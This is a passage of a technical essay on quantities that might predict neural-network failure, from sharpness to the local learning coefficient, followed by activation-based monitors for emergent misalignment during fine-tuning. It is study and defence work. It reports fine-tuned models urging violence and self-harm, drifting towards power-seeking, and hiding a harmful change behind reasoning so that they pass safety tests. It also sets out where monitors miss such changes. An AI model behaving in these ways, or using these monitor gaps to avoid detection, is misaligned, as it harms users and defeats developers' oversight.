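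The two copies do behave differently if training continues. At a learning rate of 0.01, the stability limit on sharpness is 200, so training is stable for the first copy and unstable for the second. Sharpness therefore provides information about the next training step, but that information has no bearing on the network's current answers.

One remedy is to multiply the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight. In the two-weight network, the curvature is w² for *a* and a² for *w*. Both adjusted values are a²w² = 4, so their sum is 8 in either copy. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead combines sharpness with the weight norm, because a rescaling that reduces one often increases the other.

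*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that transformers allow more than simple rescaling. In a basic attention head, for example, one can mix the entries of every query in almost any way and undo the effect by mixing the keys to match. This leaves the attention logits unchanged, so a sound measure of sharpness must not change either.

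### Sharpness after the repair

Sharpness can be a poor guide to errors on new data even when the effect of rescaling is removed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used two measures designed to resist rescaling to compare ordinary image networks with ones trained using standard techniques for reducing errors, such as adding altered copies of the training pictures. The networks trained with these techniques were often sharper, yet made fewer errors on new images. Flatter networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps among the ordinary networks, but not among those trained with altered pictures and a method meant to find flat solutions.

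They suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. In a simple two-class problem, they moved the classes closer together, so the networks had to place their boundaries more precisely. Sharpness rose, even though the networks still classified new points perfectly. Theory also gives no general support for choosing the flattest solution. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed that for some two-layer networks and data, flatness guarantees good generalisation, while for others some of the flattest solutions generalise badly.

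For language models, the best evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). They fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models on four commercial tasks, using many combinations of learning rate and batch size. For each fine-tuned model, they measured loss on held-out text and answer quality, and estimated flatness. When the model, task and fine-tuning method were fixed, lower loss was associated with better answers, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.88 in absolute value. Flatness predicted answer quality less well, and in one group the less flat models did better.

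Flatness correlated much more strongly with quality in nine models before fine-tuning, at 0.90. But larger models were both flatter and better, and when O'Neill and colleagues controlled for size, the correlation dropped to about 0.15. Flatness did seem to track how well a fine-tuned model still followed general instructions. Across eight models, the correlation was 0.71 for flatness and 0.36 for loss. Eight models is a small sample, but a measure of what fine-tuning has damaged would be useful, so this result deserves a larger test.

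*TuneAhead* (2026) helps predict the results of fine-tuning with an estimate of flatness that takes less computation. It adds random noise of a fixed size to all the weights and records the average rise in loss. The rescaling objection applies here too. For small noise with variance s², the expected rise in the two-weight network is about 2s² in the first copy and 200s² in the second. This may matter little when comparing runs that start from the same model, but it makes comparisons between different models unreliable.

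Held-out loss is more predictable than any of these measures, at least as models get larger. Simon and colleagues include test performance among the quantities that follow simple empirical laws. O'Neill and colleagues fitted one to six models from the Qwen family:

loss = floor + A/N^α

Here N is the number of weights, and the floor, A and α are constants for each task. When they trained only a small set of added weights, α was between 0.31 and 0.40, so doubling the model's size removed 19 to 24 per cent of the loss above the floor. Llama models fell close to the same curves, though nearly always slightly above them.

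But on some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size and still gave worse answers. So even measuring loss directly on held-out text is not enough to compare models from different families.

### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory takes a different approach to flatness. It deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, as in the two-weight network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the theory's central quantity to individual trained networks.

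Start at a minimum of the loss and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of it. Let V be the volume they fill. In the simplest case, as ε gets small,

V ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. If the loss is the sum of two squared weights, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. In the two-weight network, the best weights form a curve, and the region is a strip along it. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. This is true at every point on the curve. A higher sharpness makes the strip narrower but doesn't change the exponent, so the LLC avoids the rescaling objection.

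The LLC also measures complexity. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved. With *d* weights and no redundancy, λ would be d/2, but redundancy makes it smaller.

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near the minimum, with a pull towards low loss, and record the average loss. The estimate is

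λ ≈ (n/log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the minimum)

where *n* is the number of training examples. To see why this works, write β for 1/log n and consider one direction with curvature *k*. The random motion gives the distance from the minimum a variance of 1/(nβk), so the average loss rises by ½k times that, or 1/(2nβ). The curvature cancels. After multiplication by nβ, each curved direction contributes ½ and each perfectly flat one contributes nothing. With 50,000 examples and an average rise of 0.02, the estimate is about 92.

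Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, whose exact LLC is known, and the estimates were accurate. When they trained an image network, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero in every case.

For ordinary networks, nobody knows the true value, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only networks that differ in one respect. The settings for the random motion also need care, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports having to tune them to keep the calculation stable. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides test problems with known answers for checking such methods.

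Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed the models, for instance by storing the weights with fewer digits, until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less compression, which is good evidence that the estimate measures something real in large models. However, the failure they studied is loss of accuracy under compression, and nobody has shown that the LLC also predicts errors on unfamiliar text.

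A theoretical link to errors does exist. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of a network near a best possible solution. The part that depends on λ is

96√(2λLB/n)

where L and B are constants of the problem. If both are 1, the example above gives about 5.8, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula supports preferring a lower LLC, but it doesn't give a usable critical value.

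### Exponents of weight matrices

Another proposal requires no data at all. Take a layer's weight matrix W, calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW (the squares of the layer's amplification factors), and look at how quickly the large ones become rare. In many trained networks, their density falls roughly as a power law:

density ∝ x^(−α)

If α is 3, eigenvalues above 10*x* are a hundredth as common as those above *x*. If α is 2, they are a tenth as common, so the distribution has a heavier tail. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who developed the method, argue that training builds up correlations among the weights and that these produce the heavy tail.

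In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021), Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested the exponents on hundreds of published models. The exponents were better than norms at ranking models within a series and at distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones. This is useful to someone who downloads a model without its data.

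But a data-free measure can miss gross faults. Swapping the "cat" and "dog" rows of a classifier's last weight matrix, like the earlier swap of "comply" and "refuse", makes it mislabel cats and dogs but leaves WᵀW and the exponent α unchanged. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant does not change α either, but multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by a different factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, can change α without changing any of the network's answers.

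### Distance to a wrong answer

Another measure is how far an input is from a point where the network would change its answer. The simplest version is the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the runner-up's. The raw margin is hard to interpret because multiplying every score by 10 makes it ten times larger without changing any answers. This scaling doesn't affect a distance measured between inputs.

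Randomised smoothing gives such a distance with a guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, who later led the edge-of-stability experiments, proved with two colleagues that no change to the picture smaller than R can alter this majority answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve below which a fraction *p* of it lies. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

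R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The worst case is a flat boundary between the two answers, because any other shape with the same probabilities is at least as safe. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the right side of a flat boundary, it must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64. A change of 0.3 directly towards the boundary would reduce the majority to 75 per cent, and a change of 0.64 would make the vote a tie.

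The tester must estimate pA from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 per cent confident only that pA is above about 0.87, which reduces R to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, R is only about 1.2. Each certificate therefore requires many runs of the classifier. It also applies to the majority vote, which may differ from the classifier's answer to the original picture.

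This is the only candidate here with a proven critical value, and the proof covers any classifier, but the guarantee holds only for small amounts of the named load. R is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, which usually run from 0 to 1. A colour picture with 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the picture about 1.5, more than twice the guaranteed radius. If the values in two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3, the photographs are about 116 apart.

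A photo of a cow on a beach instead of in a field, or of a road in snow, is therefore far outside the guaranteed region. Pixel distance also doesn't measure how much an image's meaning changes. Shifting a finely patterned image sideways by one pixel can produce a larger distance than painting out a small but important object, even though only the second changes what the image shows. Finally, R guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a cat that the classifier confidently labels a dog can have a radius of 0.64 too.

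The mismatch is easier to see in text, where a small edit such as inserting the word "not" can reverse the right answer. A guarantee that covered every single-word edit would force the model to give the same answer with or without the "not".

### Agreement between models

Researchers measure agreement between models on the new inputs, so it accounts for the load directly. The measurement requires no labels, only several models and a count of how often two of them give the same answer.

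The method relies on a pattern in how accuracy changes. When researchers test many image classifiers on familiar pictures and on a changed set, such as photographs from a different source, the two accuracies often lie close to a straight line after each has been converted with Φ⁻¹:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = s × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Finding the slope *s* and intercept *b* this way would require labels for the new pictures. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues found that when this relation holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so we can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

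Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84 per cent of familiar inputs and 62 per cent of new ones, and a second pair agrees on 95 and 81 per cent. After applying Φ⁻¹ to these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of about 0.88 and an intercept of about −0.57. For a model with 90 per cent accuracy on familiar inputs, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, so the line predicts 0.88 × 1.28 − 0.57, or about 0.56. Converting back gives a predicted accuracy of about 71 per cent on new inputs. In practice, one would fit the line to many pairs.

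The relation doesn't hold for some kinds of change. On microscope slides of tissue from a new hospital, for example, accuracy at the old hospitals was a poor guide to accuracy at the new one. Agreement was also scattered, which a user can see without labels. If the agreement points don't form a line, the user shouldn't trust the prediction.

A drop in agreement between models does not warn of every error. If the right answers change but the inputs don't, the models give the same answers as before, so their agreement doesn't change. For example, language models trained before an election may all name the former prime minister as the current one. Models that learned the same shortcut from similar data can also make the same errors. No measure based only on the models' answers can detect an error that they all share.

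Shared origins are a particular concern for language models because developers often fine-tune many versions of one original model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined this for image and language tasks. Starting each version with a different random output layer reliably made the fine-tuned versions different enough for the method to work, while changing the order or subset of the training data did not. Groups of models with different original training data could also give good predictions. These tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so using the method on open-ended writing would first require a rule for when two answers count as the same.

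### How the candidates score

| Quantity | Named failure and load | Sufficiency | Transfer | Independent critical value | Useful lead time | Growth law | Range of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Partial | No | No | No | Unmeasured | No | No |
| Sharpness | Partial | No | No | No | Unmeasured | No | No |
| Local learning coefficient | Partial | Untested | Untested | No | Unmeasured | No | Partial |
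| Weight-matrix exponents | Partial | No | Partial | No | Unmeasured | No | Unknown |
| Certified radius | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Unmeasured | No | Yes |
| Agreement | Yes | Partial | Partial | Set by the user | Before labels arrive | No | Partial |

The first four rows score "partial" on the first test because the failure is clear but the measure contains no information about the new inputs. The certified radius gets only "partial" for sufficiency because it is a lower limit. Two pictures with a radius of 0.64 are both safe up to that distance, but one may tolerate a change of 0.7 and the other 5.

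Agreement predicts a model's accuracy, and the user decides what accuracy is acceptable, so it doesn't need a critical value in the usual sense. The user still needs to check the prediction on each new kind of data. Labelling 200 of the new inputs would measure the model's accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to discover that a model predicted to be 71 per cent accurate is really 50 per cent accurate.

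## Detecting harmful changes in a language model from its activations

Fine-tuning can make a language model harmful without making it less capable. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and stories that glorify reckless sports. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found no measurable loss of general knowledge in four models that had become harmful after fine-tuning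 on insecure code.

The load here is the fine-tuning data, and a developer needs to know when it has changed the model too much. The direct method is to pause training, ask the model dozens of open-ended questions and have a second model grade the answers, but doing this every few steps is slow and uses a lot of compute. Reading the activations uses less because the model doesn't have to generate text. Activations can also reflect the meaning of what a model is doing, which loss and sharpness can't.

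### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Researchers can find an activation direction for a trait by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this for harmlessness with five instructions to be safe and five to ignore safety. They combined each instruction with the same 30 questions, giving 150 prompts of each kind, and recorded the activations at one layer just before the model began its answer. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of 1.

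Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) under the safe instructions and (−1, −2) under the unsafe ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of this direction with any later activations measures how far they lie along it. If the average activations on neutral questions are (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (1, −1) afterwards, the dot product falls from 2.2 to 0.2, a drift of 2 towards the unsafe end.

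Both groups contain the same questions, so the subtraction largely removes the subject matter. It does not remove other differences between the two sets of instructions, such as their tone, so the direction may measure something besides harmlessness.

### Seven readings in four models

Nghiem and colleagues found directions for seven traits in each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. They then fine-tuned the models and took all seven readings every ten steps, averaging over 115 neutral prompts.

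Each run fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The four calibration data sets were insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. Of the three data sets held out for testing, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation made the models harmful, but number sequences with sinister associations did not.

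They asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, had GPT-4o grade the answers, and labelled the checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its usable answers were misaligned. With 72 usable answers, that means at least five. This label is noisy, since a model with a true rate of exactly 6 per cent would give five or more misaligned answers only a little over 40 per cent of the time. Even a perfect reading of the activations would therefore probably produce some errors near the threshold.

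Nghiem and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of readings that varies most between runs. This main axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variance in drift across the 48 calibration runs. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Overlap between the seven directions explains part of the axis's large share. When the researchers simulated random drift of the same size, the main axis accounted for at most 54.5 per cent of the variance in 95 per cent of the simulations.

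For the alarm, they trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict a model's misalignment rate from its readings. The alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6 per cent. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from the three data sets they had kept back, of which 217 were dangerous, and compared it with monitors that used other measurements:

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
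|---|---|---|
| All seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven readings missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 safe ones. Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent, so the choice of traits matters as well as their number.

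The autoencoder result is only weak evidence against using features. These autoencoders had 256 features, compared with 30 million in the transcoder that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each took a few seconds to train. Other versions missed up to 41.9 per cent, but an autoencoder with more features might do better. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it makes a model more misaligned, and suppressing it makes the model less so.

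The honesty direction is a better single number to monitor than the main axis. A monitor that used only the honesty direction missed 2.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, far fewer than the main axis did, and Nghiem and colleagues chose that direction using calibration data alone. Fine-tuning moves these models most along the main axis, but harmless fine-tuning can move them the same way.

### Equal readings, different behaviour

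Two of the Llama runs ended with almost the same value on the main axis, about 0.49. The model gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 29.2 per cent of the time after training on subtle misinformation. The main axis therefore fails the sufficiency test. The individual trait readings in the full monitor differed between the two runs and could be used to distinguish them.

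Nghiem and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that differed only in the answers the model learned from. Both runs used the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, but one paired them with reckless stories and the other with cautious ones. The reckless stories produced misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent, depending on the model, and the cautious ones produced rates below 0.5 per cent. In Llama, the cautious stories moved the seven readings 72 per cent as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21 per cent as high.

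Across these runs, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. The six missed checkpoints had measured rates between 6 and 8.4 per cent, where the label is least reliable. Four of them were from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

The seven readings therefore respond to harmful content as well as to the amount of fine-tuning. To test whether they are sufficient to predict misbehaviour, researchers would need to compare how often models with nearly the same readings but different histories misbehave. Changing the training method is a rough version of that test. Nghiem and colleagues applied the same monitors to full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. The monitors still ranked checkpoints well, but they predicted misalignment rates that were too low and missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Similar readings can thus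 occur with different amounts of misalignment, depending on the training method.

### When the calibration no longer applies

The monitor transferred well to one larger model and badly to another. On Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, a random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints and flagged 7.4 per cent of safe ones. On a Qwen model of the same size, the same random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, while a simpler linear formula missed 34.5 per cent of them. After Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated the random forest on the Qwen model's own fine-tuning runs, it missed 16.4 per cent. They suggest that transfer works when the new model drifts in a similar way to the calibration models, but they do not specify how much the drift can differ.

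Calibration also requires examples of failure. With no harmful-advice data in the calibration set, the monitors still missed only 7.6 per cent of the checkpoints that harmful advice had made dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues then removed the extreme-sports data too. This left three dangerous calibration checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitors for these three models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. A laboratory would have the same problem measuring toughness with specimens that never broke.

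A more basic limitation is that the readings measure only change since fine-tuning began. When the starting model was already misaligned, the alarm never went off, and recalibration did not make it reliable. Similarly, an inspector who recorded only a crack's growth since the last visit would underestimate the danger from an old crack.

Long training runs cause the opposite error, false alarms. Over 626 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the models drifted so far along the main axis that an alarm based on that axis flagged about 69 per cent of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues then added the number of steps and the average drift per step to the monitor's inputs. False alarms fell to 2.8 per cent or less in all four models, and the monitor still detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs of training on risky financial advice.

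### An alarm without advance warning

In 24 of the test runs, both the measured misalignment rate and the monitor's prediction crossed 6 per cent. The alarm went off early in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead time was zero. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run the full set of questions. For that purpose its false alarms are less wasteful than they seem, since all five in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous.

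They do not offer a growth law, and any such law would have to account for the training method. With LoRA, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps, whereas with full fine-tuning it reached its final level within 10.

The 6 per cent threshold is not a critical value in the engineer's sense either, because it reflects a decision about how much misalignment to call dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues did fix it in advance, using only the calibration runs, but a model at 7 per cent is not much different from one at 5.

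### Is emergent misalignment one failure?

The monitor predicts a single misalignment rate, but models with the same rate can be harmful in different ways. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly equal overall rates often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on insecure code tended to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while fine-tuning on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

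Fracture mechanics has a milder version of this problem, because the faces of a crack can open or slide and each kind of movement has its own K. A developer of a medical chatbot might similarly need one measurement for dangerous advice and another for power-seeking.

The failure can also depend on superficial properties of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. The main axis that Nghiem and colleagues found was stable across their data sets, but nobody has shown that it would stay stable under changes like these.

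### Reasoning can hide the change

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied Nghiem and colleagues' published code to Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers. The copies then answered unrelated questions about whether they would take opportunities to expand their own resources or influence. The table compares them with a copy that learned only from correct advice:

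| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 100% |
| Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning off | 5 points | 15 points | 30 points | 43 points |
| Fall in acceptable answers, reasoning on | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point | 12 points |

With reasoning switched off, the answers got steadily worse as the internal reading rose. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect any change until the harmful share was above 75 per cent. The 75 per cent model would therefore pass a safety test run with reasoning on, but the same weights would behave much worse if an operator turned reasoning off to save money. Like the test of the rope that holds 100 kilograms, the safety test covers only one condition.

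The internal reading detected the hidden change, but it also shifted after harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice the distance that harmful content then added, without making the answers worse. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20 per cent of the full shift on some traits. Kaplan concludes that a reading can indicate harm only when compared with one from a matched harmless run, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model a second time, on good answers to the same questions.

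### Other measures of the same change

The "evil persona" direction in the first table is a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They built persona vectors from descriptions of character traits, used them to monitor and predict personality changes during fine-tuning, and limited those changes by steering the model's activations. Nghiem and colleagues recreated the evil direction by comparing activations during evil and helpful answers. With a linear formula, this direction missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised a false alarm on a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, false alarms fell to 8.4 per cent but misses rose to 14.7 per cent. One direction therefore contains much of the information, but the seven together gave fewer errors of both kinds.

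A measure taken from the training process might give developers the lead time that the activation readings lack. Physicists describe an abrupt change with an order parameter, a quantity that is near zero before the change and clearly nonzero after it, such as the magnetisation of iron as it cools. Arnold and Lörch (2025) applied this idea to the behaviour of models during fine-tuning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that they found behaviour changes well after a peak in the gradient norm. But developers can't confirm a peak until it has passed, and harmless fine-tuning may well produce peaks too, so they would also need to measure how often this signal gives false alarms.

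Some behaviours may also change before others. *Emergent Misalignment* studied a 7-billion-weight Qwen model at every checkpoint of fine-tuning. In medical training, hallucination (stating invented facts) rose about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did. In maths training, hallucination rose but malicious behaviour did not follow. An alarm based on hallucination would therefore have given early warning of malicious behaviour in medical training, but a false alarm in maths training.

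Costa and Vicente propose two measures that anyone who can question a model could use. They had each model play 100 characters and, as each character, rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. Susceptibility measures how much the average ratings differ between characters. Robustness measures how consistently a character rates the same statement, and equals 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings.

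Fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 70 per cent across four model families and lowered robustness by 75 per cent. Answers also became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 73 per cent afterwards. Costa and Vicente think the model has become worse at representing distinct, consistent characters, which they call persona-model collapse.

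Robustness is a poor warning sign of harmful changes because fine-tuning on secure code also lowered it by 60 per cent. When robustness falls by 60 per cent, the standard deviation rises to two and a half times its original value, and when it falls by 75 per cent, the standard deviation quadruples. Normal values also differ greatly between developers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), model family accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in robustness.

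Susceptibility distinguishes harmful from harmless training better, but the size of the change varies. Training on insecure code raised it by 37 to 112 per cent. Training on three kinds of harmful advice raised it by 4 to 16 per cent in two Qwen models, for which Costa and Vicente used a lower learning rate. An alarm set at 30 per cent would have detected every insecure-code model and none of the models trained on harmful advice. In an earlier version of their work, Costa and Vicente compared susceptibility with the range found in 13 leading models, and all four insecure-code models fell outside it. Such a range is a reasonable first attempt at an independent critical value, although the smaller increases from harmful advice might well stay within it.

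### From overlapping features to drift

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that narrow training has broad effects because of superposition. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others with similar directions, and some of those may be harmful.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations a distance δ along the direction *u* of a feature for risky advice. If a second feature has the direction *v*, and both directions have a length of 1, the second feature's reading changes by

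δ(u · v)

The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the directions. At 60 degrees, the second feature gains half as much as the first, and at 87 degrees it gains about 5 per cent as much. If *v* is the direction for a trait such as power-seeking, the same formula gives the drift that a monitor would measure.

Minegishi and colleagues tested their explanation on five models with 2 to 27 billion weights, using sparse autoencoders to find the features. Features linked to data that cause emergent misalignment were closer to harmful features than features linked to other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 per cent, substantially more than removing examples at random did.

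This work comes closest to linking individual features to the drift of a whole model. It suggests that developers could estimate the driving force before training from how closely the data resemble harmful features. They would still have to measure how much drift a model can withstand before it misbehaves. The estimate may depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, because of feature splitting. Filtering left about two thirds of the misalignment in place, so closeness to toxic features may be only part of the driving force.

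### Drift within a conversation

A model's activations can also drift during a conversation, although its weights stay the same. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average over these roles to the model's average activations when it answers as itself. A higher reading along this axis means that the model is behaving more like its usual helpful assistant and less like another character.

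In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In some of these conversations, the models went on to encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts.

To test whether the reading predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and a harmless question, took a reading during the answer, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The correlation between a low reading and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, which, when squared, means the reading accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis fails the sufficiency test. The axis is more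 informative at the assistant end, where harmful answers were very rare.

Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the reading from the user's latest message. The message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model ended up on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. If each message pushed the model a certain distance, the message should have predicted the movement well.

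Suppose instead that an emotional message always leads to a reading of 2 and a technical question always leads to a reading of 8. An emotional message then lowers the reading by 6 if it follows a technical question, but does not change it if it follows another emotional message. The latest message is enough to predict the reading, but the change also depends on the message before it.

So the position behaves more like the stretch of a spring, which depends on the present load, than like the length of a crack, which stays the same when the load comes off. In one conversation, a user had Qwen play a broker of inside information, which moved its position far from the assistant end. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought the position back, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

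A conversation can still escalate, because each message from the user depends on what came before. Some kinds of drift may also build up as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues note that this appears to happen because the model gives less and less attention to its opening instructions.

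### Holding the reading in place

Lu and colleagues went on to prevent the reading from falling too low, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activations *h* with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 5 and the reading h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activations don't change.

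The researchers set the limit τ close to the assistant's typical reading and applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use a role to extract them, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. If 80 out of 100 such prompts worked before, 32 would still work after a 60 per cent reduction.

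### Why causal influence is not enough

Capping provides good evidence that changing the position on the axis changes how often harmful answers occur. Sufficiency is a much stronger requirement. It means that once we know the position, no other fact about the model improves the prediction.

Temperature affects whether steel breaks, and warming a brittle plate can keep it from breaking. But two plates at the same temperature may have cracks 1 millimetre and 100 millimetres long, so temperature alone can't show which is about to break.

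Suppose the percentage of harmful answers is 5*a* + 10*b*, where *a* is the distance from the assistant end and *b* is how malicious the character is. An angel with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0 gives harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and a demon with *a* = 4 and *b* = 3 does so 50 per cent of the time. Reducing *a* from 4 to 1 lowers both rates by 15 percentage points, even though measuring *a* beforehand would not distinguish the two characters.

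Nghiem and colleagues chose which layer to read by adding the trait directions to the activations and checking how strongly the models' answers changed. The directions therefore causally influenced the answers, but the main axis built from them still gave the same value for two Llama models with very different misalignment rates.

A measure can also predict failure without causing it. A fuel gauge shows when a car is about to stop, but moving the needle by hand won't keep the car running. So steering experiments are a good way to find candidates for a damage parameter, but testing whether a candidate is sufficient requires comparing models that have the same reading.

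### Results on the seven tests

| Quantity | Named failure and load | Sufficiency | Transfer | Independent critical value | Useful lead time | Growth law | Range of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main drift axis | Partial | No | Partial | Partial | Unmeasured | No | Partial |
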